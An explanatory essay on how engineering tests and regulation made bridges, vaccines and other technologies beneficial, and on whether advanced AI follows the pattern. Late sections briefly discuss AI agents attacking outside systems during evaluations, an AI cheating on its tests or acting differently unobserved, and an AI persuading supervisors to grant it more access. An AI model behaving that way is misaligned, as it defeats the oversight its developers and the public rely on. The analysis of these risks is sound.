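# Why ordinary technologies do good without intentions, and whether advanced AI breaks the pattern

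## How bridges, vaccines and search engines do good without wanting anything

Most technologies have no motives. A bridge carries traffic over a river, a vaccine prepares the immune system for an infection, and a search engine finds web pages. Their effects are still good on the whole because engineers, companies, public agencies and customers decide what a product is for, test it, watch it in use and change it when it goes wrong.

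People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can also do good without good intentions. Much AI safety research aims to build systems with good intentions, or something close to them, because the researchers expect a very capable system without them to be dangerous whatever protections surround it. Others expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They trust *external safeguards*, meaning protections outside the product itself, such as inspection, staged release, monitoring, liability and regulation. Judging between these positions requires some knowledge of how such safeguards work for earlier technologies and what they depend on.

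### Intentions and effects

The most widely used definition of good intentions in an AI system comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he used the more specific name *intent alignment*. The definition covers the AI's motive but not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples because it believes the operator likes them counts as aligned, even though the operator prefers oranges.

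A system has *beneficial impact* if its effects are good, whatever it is trying to do. Some writers call this impact alignment or outcome alignment. Good intent does not guarantee beneficial impact, and the mistakes can be much larger than the shopping error in the apples example. Christiano notes that an aligned assistant might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A system can also have beneficial impact without any intentions, as a sound bridge does.

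It would be odd to call the bridge misaligned on that account. Christiano notes that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability, and that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it cannot recognize or communicate with its operator. Bridges and vaccines fall far below that level. A search engine is a less clear case, because the software does take in what a user types and selects pages to match. But Google's engineers decide what counts as a match, and the fact that they tuned the software toward some measure does not show that it has a motive. Similarly, Christiano points out that although evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, it does not follow that humans are trying to maximize it.

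People supply the purpose of all these products. A highway department wants a crossing, and designers draw up a plan for one. The committee that writes the bridge code decides how much risk of failure is tolerable. A vaccine has a manufacturer who hopes to sell it, a regulator who can refuse it, doctors who recommend it and parents who accept or decline it. These people need not be especially benevolent, and some mainly want money. They share a way of working, the *engineering loop*, in which they specify a product, build it, test it, release it in stages, watch for failures and correct them.

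### Bridges

Nobody can build a thousand copies of a bridge and count how many fall down. Bridge engineers therefore do much of their testing on paper, with margins for what they do not know. The national bridge code in the United States comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), and since 1994 it has included a method called load and resistance factor design. "Load" here means the forces that weight, traffic and wind produce in a part of the bridge, and "resistance" means the force that the part can bear. Trucks vary and so does steel, so the designer multiplies each load Q by a load factor γ, usually above 1, and the resistance R by a resistance factor φ, usually 1 or less. The design passes if

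γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … ≤ φR

Less certain loads have larger load factors. The California Department of Transportation's *Bridge Design Practice* (2024) gives 1.25 for the weight of the structure's own components and 1.75 for traffic. If the structure's weight and traffic each produce 100 units of force in a girder, the designer must provide for 125 + 175 = 300 units, although the expected total is nearer 200. With a resistance factor of 0.9, the girder needs a calculated strength of at least 300 / 0.9, or about 333 units.

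The authors of the code chose these factors to reach a target called the reliability index, β. AISC's *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* (2022), from the American Institute of Steel Construction, explains the idea with two bell curves, one for load and one for resistance. Subtract load from resistance and the result is a third curve, most of it safely above zero. The index is the number of standard deviations between the mean of that curve and zero. With σ for the standard deviation of each quantity, and on the assumption that the two vary independently,

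β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

The code's target is 3.5, which puts the calculated chance that load exceeds resistance at about 0.00023, the area under a normal curve more than 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. AASHTO (2010) rounds this to 2 in 10,000 over a 75-year design life, or about 2.7 in a million per year.

That figure is for a single member, such as one girder. A whole bridge usually does better, as the engineer Dennis Mertz explains in *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a column on the bridge code in ASPIRE magazine. When an overloaded girder begins to give, the concrete deck can shift load onto neighboring girders before the first one fails completely.

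The choice of 3.5 came from existing bridges rather than a theory of acceptable risk. Researchers calculated the index for about 200 representative bridges from around the country. The values varied widely, but 3.5 was typical of recent practice, so the code writers adopted it and tuned the factors until new designs clustered around it. Mertz acknowledges that the level of safety remains "relatively subjective", since engineers regarded the old bridges as safe because very few had failed. The mathematics made the standard uniform, but the standard itself came from decades of building bridges and seeing what happened to them. Engineers still revise the code this way. AISC describes a project that used weight measurements of moving trucks at 32 sites to check the older assumptions, after which AASHTO raised its load factors for metal fatigue.

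### Search engines

Software engineers, unlike bridge builders, can try a change on real users and reverse it the same afternoon. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes how the company tests changes to its search engine. Outside workers called Search Quality Raters follow published guidelines to judge how well a set of results meets a request. Google uses their scores as a benchmark, and the scores do not directly affect any page's ranking. In side-by-side experiments, raters see the results with and without a proposed change and report which they prefer and why.

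Google also runs live experiments called A/B tests. It turns on a proposed change for a small share of users, usually starting at 0.1%, and compares them with a control group. Staff look at what people clicked, how long they took to click and how often they gave up on a query. Because the users are chosen at random, the groups should be alike except for the change, so the change probably caused any difference too large to be chance. Engineers and data scientists then review the results and decide whether to launch it.

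For 2023, Google reported 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments, 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches. The pace was similar four years earlier, when it reported more than 17,000 live experiments and about 3,600 launches. These self-reported counts show that Google tests a great deal, but they don't measure whether the results are good. Clicks and abandoned queries are *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of what people care about, and no experiment will detect a harm that doesn't affect any of the proxies.

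The method is very sensitive to harms that do appear in the data. Google handles billions of searches a day, so even a thousandth of that traffic supplies millions of observations daily, far more than vaccine developers have.

### Vaccines

A new vaccine goes through trials of increasing size. In phase 1, researchers give it to a small group of volunteers, mainly to look for immediate harm. Phase 2 usually involves hundreds of people and helps them choose the dose. In phase 3, thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a comparison such as a placebo, and researchers count illnesses and side effects in both groups. If the regulator approves the vaccine, monitoring continues during ordinary use through planned studies (phase 4) and reports from doctors and families.

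The later stages matter because of a limit in arithmetic. Suppose that n people receive a vaccine and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk per person is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that the trial leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3, and for small risks this reduces to

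p ≈ 3/n

If a trial of 10,000 infants finds no cases of a particular harm, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes its use under regulatory guidance. A harm that strikes 1 infant in 10,000 would produce no cases in about 37% of trials that size, so finding none could not rule it out. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) reports that the safety record of most new vaccines at approval is based on about 5,000 to 10,000 people.

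The standard example is RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhea. The United States licensed it on August 31, 1998. It turned out to cause intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel folds into another and blocks the bowel.

A few cases of intussusception appeared in the trials before approval, so the 3/n rule gives only the scale of the problem. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. Across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, there were five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. About two thirds of the infants were in the vaccine groups, so if the vaccines had no effect on the bowel, at least five of the six cases would fall in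 those groups by chance nearly 40% of the time. The investigators found no link. As a precaution, the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises CDC on vaccines asked for monitoring after approval.

In December 1998, reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination began to reach the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a national database open to doctors, manufacturers and parents. By July 1999 there were 15. Some infants develop the condition anyway, and CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* explains that, with about 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 cases were expected in the week after a dose by coincidence alone. The database had 11 from the same period, which did not prove that the vaccine was causing cases. CDC was still worried because doctors report only some of the cases they see, and preliminary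 figures from a California health plan and from Minnesota also pointed to a raised risk. The pattern was also unusual. CDC's later account, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, notes that most cases followed the first dose and came within a week of vaccination, and that all other vaccines together had produced four such reports in the preceding eight years.

On July 16, 1999, the CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the RotaShield vaccine, before anyone had established that it caused intussusception. In a later study across 19 states, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as others to develop the condition three to seven days after the first dose. In a second study, of more than 460,000 children, they were 30 times as likely. The two studies led to an estimate of one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated, a rate too low for trials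 of the usual size to detect. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

Surveillance data could not settle whether withdrawing the vaccine was the right response, because people had to decide what would count as a good effect, and for whom. One or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants would mean about 400 to 800 a year if every child in a country with four million annual births received the vaccine. Rotavirus was putting more than 50,000 American children in the hospital each year and killing 20 to 40, according to CDC. CDC's explanation of the decision cites the seriousness of intussusception and the perception that rehydration by mouth could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. Rotavirus was then killing an estimated 600,000 children a year worldwide, and a health ministry in a country with many of those deaths might reasonably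 have accepted the same risk.

The developers of the next rotavirus vaccines changed their tests. Merck was already working on one, RotaTeq, and designed its main trial around this rare harm. Heyse and colleagues describe a plan to enroll at least 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, and to add 10,000 more if the evidence was still too thin. The trial needed the extra infants and ended with about 70,000. An independent board learned after each confirmed case whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo, and could recommend stopping the trial if the tally crossed a limit fixed in advance. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk crossed that limit 85% to 91% of the time. The trial found no increase in risk. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that a trial of the other new vaccine, Rotarix,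 in more than 60,000 infants also found no increase.

By the 3/n rule, even a trial with 35,000 vaccinated infants cannot rule out a risk smaller than roughly 9 in 100,000. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that monitoring after approval has since found about 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 in several countries. Both vaccines remain in wide use.

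### What the loop needs

Six conditions made the engineering loop work in these cases. The list is a synthesis of the cases, not an established standard, and it could reasonably be divided differently.

1. A specified job. A bridge must carry stated loads for 75 years, and a rotavirus vaccine must prevent one disease. Without a stated job, nobody can say what would count as a failure. The job of a search engine is vaguer, and Google needs published guidelines to tell its raters what a useful result is.

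2. Tests that resemble use. Live experiments use real searches, and vaccine trials enroll infants much like those who will later receive the product. The likeness is never complete. Regulators asked for further studies of RotaTeq after the trial because infants in routine care may differ from infants in trials.

3. Failures that are noticed and traced. RotaShield's harm appeared within days and showed up on an X-ray, at a rate of about 1 in 10,000. CDC contrasts it with paralysis from the oral polio vaccine, at about one case per million doses, and with suspected harms that develop slowly, which are much harder to pin on a cause.

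4. Failures that are survivable. This means that enough people and institutions come through the failure to learn from it, and individuals may still die. The collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis in 2007 killed 13 people, and engineers could still investigate it and inspect other bridges. All 15 infants in the first RotaShield reports recovered, though eight needed surgery.

5. Correction faster than spread. RotaShield was on the market for less than a year, and in the populations that CDC studied, fewer than 13% of infants had received it. Google starts with one user in a thousand. Where correction is slow the damage accumulates, as it did with leaded gasoline, which governments took decades to remove.

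6. A product that does not work against its tests or its correction. Engineers seldom state this condition, because ordinary products meet it without any effort on their part. A girder does not hold itself straighter while an inspector is underneath, and RotaShield acted on the bowel in the same way in a trial as in a clinic. A manufacturer may hide bad results or fight a recall, and regulators have to guard against that, but the vaccine itself can do neither.

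## The view that institutions, more than engineering, made technology beneficial

A number of historians, economists and critics think technology's wider record is worse than that of bridges, vaccines and search engines. Where a technology turned out well, they give much of the credit to the legislators, unions and inspectors who forced its owners to change it. On this view, engineers can run every test honestly and still produce something harmful, because someone with a particular interest decided what the product was for.

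### Who sets the purpose

The classic statement of this view is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Its best-known example is the roughly 200 unusually low overpasses on the Long Island parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner, a political theorist, repeats a biography's claim that Robert Moses, the official who had them built, wanted to keep out twelve-foot buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transit. Later scholars dispute the story. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the parkways were closed to buses anyway. Even so, a bridge can satisfy every load factor in the code and still shut people out, because its reliability index doesn't measure who can use it.

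Winner's second case has a clearer motive. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on molding machines for his Chicago reaper factory in order to break the molders' union. The machines made worse castings than his skilled workers had, at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, once the union was broken.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was an engineering success and cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

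These cases complicate the first of the six conditions, a specified job. Engineers can check whether a product does its specified job, but that doesn't show whether the job was fair. Winner also argues that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix it in place. This poses a difficulty for a method that relies on releasing a product and correcting it later.

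In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson ask who gets the gains from new technology. They dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, which Johnson explains in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* as the notion that better technology brings higher wages, more opportunity and better health. Suppose a machine lets a mill grind the same amount of flour with half the workers. Output per worker has doubled, but the owner has no reason to hire anyone or raise pay. For wages to rise, the technology has to create new tasks that make workers more valuable, and the workers need enough power to claim a share. Mills improved in medieval Europe, but ordinary living standards rose little. Much of the surplus went into cathedrals, according to The Irish Times's review of the book (2023).

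Critics think the book overstates its case. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith calls some of its examples of harmful inventions very odd. One involves Fritz Haber, whose chemistry was used to make poison gas but also the fertilizer that now grows food for billions of people. Loungani, reviewing the book for the International Monetary Fund, accepts more of the history and concludes from it that organizing workers is the most important remedy. Neither objection applies to the narrower point that total output can grow for a long time while most people see little of it.

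### Leaded gasoline

Harms that are bad for nearly everyone test the engineering loop more directly. In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead improved engine performance (Michigan Public, 2021), and within two years drivers could buy gasoline that contained it.

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee had about seven months, in which it examined 252 men, many of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer experience might reveal slower and less obvious disease and asked for more research. For the next four decades the industry paid for most of that research,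 and its scientists maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless.

The third condition, that people notice failures and trace them, was not met. RotaShield's harm appeared within days, in one organ. Lead from exhaust takes years to lower a child's test scores or raise an adult's blood pressure, and both have many other causes. A larger sample would not have helped the committee much, because the men had not been exposed for long enough and nearly everyone in a city breathed some of the same air. By the time the evidence was strong, leaded gasoline had spread far ahead of efforts to correct the problem. Until the 1970s almost all gasoline sold anywhere contained lead, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*.

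The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Other countries took much longer. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline less than twenty years before Algeria, the last to use it, ran out in July 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme had campaigned to end its use since 2002. Its director, quoted in Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, described court cases in the United States and Britain and threats against local partners. The agency estimates that ending the use of leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

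### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who found the lead additive, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1928. CFCs replaced gases that could poison a household or catch fire. In a 1930 demonstration, Midgley inhaled the new gas and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither very toxic nor flammable.

CFCs passed the tests people thought to run, but they failed the second condition because nobody had tested them in the stratosphere, where much of the gas eventually went. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland calculated that sunlight there would break CFCs apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had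 fallen by about a third. NASA's satellites had recorded the same drop, but the agency's software had flagged the readings as probable errors.

No country could protect the ozone above it by regulating only its own CFCs. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the chemicals. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

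Governments acted faster on CFCs than they did on lead, partly through luck. Chemists had predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer before anyone measured the damage, so scientists already had a likely cause when they found it. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it had some prospect of selling the replacements.

### Steamboat boilers

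The harm from a bad boiler was immediate and obvious. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on the western rivers of the United States in the three decades after 1816, and 45 in the rest of the country. On April 25, 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law within months.

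*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why the law did very little. The law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income from the work was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so a strict inspector could expect to lose customers. A second law, in 1852, had the government pay inspectors. They now had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat had to carry a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with it to get more speed.

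It is tempting to say that the industry was out of control until Congress acted, but the figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled do not support that. Averaging their yearly rates for the western rivers gives this picture:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | about 44 |
| 1847–1851 | about 9 |
| 1853–1860 | about 2 |

Most of the improvement came before the effective law. Mechanics had learned to build better boilers, and by 1852 many boats had a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while the boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened. But traffic grew about 36-fold between 1825 and 1851, so explosions rose from four or five a year to between 10 and 17, even though each mile became safer. Engineers were correcting the boilers more slowly than the boats were spreading, so the fifth condition was not met.

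Langlois and colleagues tested both laws statistically and found that the 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions from 1853 to 1860 were about 60% below the earlier trend, although the gap narrowed toward the end. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than the regulations did. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. The institute's team burst boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including one that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. Boatmen kept arguing about the causes until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

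Regulators made mistakes too. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury introduced a patented safety guard under the new law and working engineers revolted against it.

### Whether the record counts against the engineering loop

The steamboat figures suggest that both engineering and law deserve credit. Mechanics cut the risk per mile by about four fifths without an effective law, and the law then cut it well below the trend. Public bodies were also part of the vaccine and bridge cases. The CDC suspended RotaShield, and an association of state officials writes the bridge code. So it seems more accurate to say that the engineering loop includes law and politics than that it always fails. It works badly when the people able to correct a product gain from leaving it alone, and someone outside then has to give them a reason to act.

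Outsiders find it easier to make an industry safer after a disaster. Langlois and colleagues estimate that boiler explosions made steamboats about as deadly per mile as cars were for most of the twentieth century, yet Congress acted because a hundred or more people could die at once within sight of a city. Leaded gasoline killed far more people, but never in a single visible disaster like the explosion of the steamboat *Moselle*.

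Unlike a boiler that bursts, McCormick's machines did what their buyer wanted. Regulators can stop boilers from bursting without settling a deep disagreement about what boilers are for. But when a product moves money or power from one group to another, the people who gain will not agree that anything has gone wrong, and monitoring data will not settle the argument.

Lists of ordinary technologies are also subject to survivorship bias. People tend to list the ones that society kept, so bridges come to mind sooner than leaded gasoline or asbestos insulation. The three cases above, however, were chosen for their harms, and even there people survived to find the cause and most of the damage eventually stopped. This is a fair reply about the average technology, although decades of avoidable deaths came first. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, since any technology that had destroyed civilization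 would have left nobody to list it.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that the damage to the ozone layer could have been much worse. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs does. If the chemical industry had used bromine compounds instead, he thought, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before scientists were ready to understand it. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

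### Whose intentions matter for AI

Two talks in November 2026 applied this tradition to AI. Both respond to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, but in very different ways.

Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejects the phrase "normal technology." In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) she argues that calling AI normal presents it as part of an inevitable march of progress, which hides the role of companies and governments in choosing its direction. She equally dismisses people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity, because she thinks they exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. She also denies that AI works as advertised.

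Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, borrows the phrase "normal technology" for a narrower claim. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes people taking up AI in the usual way. A few enthusiasts show what is possible, others try it, and they keep what they find useful. He told an audience of historians that they already know AI tools help with historical research. He makes an exception to this pattern for workers whose managers force a tool on them, since in that case the managers adopt it. He has little interest in the ideas of Silicon Valley's leaders and would rather study what happens in workplaces and homes.

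Vinsel has the stronger argument about whether AI is useful. But a product can be useful to its buyers and still do harm, as leaded gasoline did. Watters's view of who decides is closer to that of Acemoglu and Johnson, who write that digital technology is "moving excessively toward automation, surveillance, data collection, and advertising". Acemoglu told the podcast Pitchfork Economics that nothing guarantees shared prosperity if AI stays in the hands of powerful companies without countervailing powers.

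If they are right, the intentions that matter most are those of the people who own AI systems and the officials who regulate them. Intent alignment does not remove this problem and may make it worse. An AI that reliably tries to do what its operator wants would have suited McCormick, and it would work equally well for a company that tunes a social media feed to hold people's attention. An AI company that picks and pays its own outside testers resembles a boat owner under the 1838 law. The steamboat laws suggest that it matters a good deal whether the testers have criteria to apply and whether a bad result can keep the product off the market.

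This view is much less useful if an AI system can itself work against its tests. In all three histories the resistance came from people, as it did when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. An AI that could cheat on its own would still need better owners and stricter regulators, but they would need a way to find out what it does when nobody is testing it.

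## The view that AI will remain a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can control advanced AI by much the same means that worked on earlier technologies, without first giving it good intentions. They would rely mainly on external safeguards. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that Watters and Vinsel were answering, in April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Kapoor was a doctoral candidate. Their view has become the main alternative to the expectation that AI will become a superintelligence.

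### What "normal" means

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. In each case, the word means that AI is a tool people can and should control, rather than something like a new species. Evidence about current systems directly tests only the description. Someone could accept that today's AI is a tool and still doubt that it will remain one. Most critics of the essay dispute the prediction.

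Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in this sense, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that the word misled some readers and write that in an ideal world they would have called the original essay "AI as Technology." They also do not think AI's social effects are predictable. They note that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had expected from AI had not happened.

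They also limit the claim to what they regard as the median outcome, a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and its economic effects unfold over decades. They decline to guess what comes after that, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have planned for electricity. The essay does not cover military AI.

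### From invention to use

The argument starts from the steps between a new capability and its effects. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and organizations then adopt the products, and diffusion, the wider spread through society, often requires them to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines.

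Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis first. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt other complicated models slowly.

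If AI does good and harm mainly once people deploy it, then the time between invention and widespread use lets regulators and companies find and fix failures while few people depend on the product. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since qualified that premise. After AI agents attacked outside computer systems during evaluations, they acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. Slow adoption by customers does not protect against these dangers.

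### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the word "intelligence," which they consider too vague to measure on one scale. They instead distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player but has no power beyond the board. Human biology has barely changed since the Stone Age, but modern tools have given people the power to alter the climate.

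The distinction divides the usual fear about AI into two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and people lose control of them as they gain power. Researchers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems safe through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can decide how much power to hand over. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan told the podcast Hard Fork that power belongs both to an AI system and to the environment where people deploy it, and that people control the environment. His October 2026 interview with Ezra Klein, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes its title from the same idea. Klein framed the interview as a choice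 between AI as an "alien mind" and AI as something close enough to past revolutions for people to have a road map.

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superhuman levels within a few years. The reply objects to dropping the word "intelligence." It cites a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human, even though a jumbo jet clearly is, because size has many dimensions and nobody can agree on how to combine them. The objection is right, but it has little effect on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they already grant that capabilities will keep rising.

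More depends on whether people will withhold power from a capable system. They might hand it over for profit. A system might also gain power nobody meant to give it, by persuading people or breaking into computers.

### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world mental tasks to resemble chess, where AI far outperforms people. They think trained people are already close to the best possible performance at many other tasks, because the remaining error comes from chance. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

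The scoring of forecasts makes the first prediction more exact. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person stated and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster averages a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22, so a flawless AI could improve on that person by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect predict that the second term is already small for geopolitical events.

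The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the limit is at the human level. Its members write that in 1980 the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams and software later did better still. They concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since it may be closer to its limit than most skills.

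Another difficulty with the word "irreducible" is that the true chance q is only the chance given what a forecaster could know. A system that read every local newspaper in a country might find that an election outcome has a 90% chance when it looks like 70% to everyone else, and its best possible average would fall from 0.21 to 0.09. The floor therefore depends on the information available, and AI can take in far more information than a team of people can.

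Persuasion is harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that subjects in one set of tests only said whether they believed a claim, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure. Neither result shows that an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to ask people to do themselves real harm, and no ethics board would approve that. The AI Futures Project replies that someone who had seen only one village would not have predicted how persuasive Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan could be.

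The authors gave neither prediction a date or a margin, and they admit they aren't sure how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses such as impatience, so people could disagree about what would refute the predictions. The prediction about persuasion matters more. An AI that forecast elections slightly better than people do would not be very dangerous, but one that could reliably persuade its supervisors to give it more access would defeat the plan of withholding power.

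Hacking is the other way AI could gain power that nobody granted it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are across tasks, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

### Control without approving every action

Even a system with limited power needs supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods taken mostly from computer security and the engineering of complex systems. These lie between the two approaches that public debate tends to offer, in which either a person approves every action or developers train the model so well that people can leave safety decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think both approaches have a small role. If a person must approve everything, they soon start approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

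Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the agent gets only the access it needs, so it can pay suppliers on an approved list but cannot add to the list. Monitoring software alerts an employee when a payment looks unusual. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the day's total passes a set amount, and a fail-safe holds the money if anything malfunctions. Each payment can be reversed for a day before it becomes final. Every few months an auditor checks whether the agent has been doing its job. The employees read a few alerts a day instead of a thousand invoices. None of these measures requires them to know what the agent is trying to do.

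Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory work came to consist of running machines. They also expect companies to pay for it, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Where a company can leave others to bear the harm from its mistakes, they want regulators to step in, and they cite steamboats and meatpacking as industries where that worked. They are less confident about harms that are hard to trace, such as those from social media feeds. Researchers still dispute what damage the feeds do, and neither the market nor regulators have corrected them.

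### Earned trust

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the goal literally, works out that power and resources would help, and eventually uses up what humanity needs to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would put such a system in a position to do this, because organizations try a new system on minor work and give it more consequential work only after it has proved reliable.

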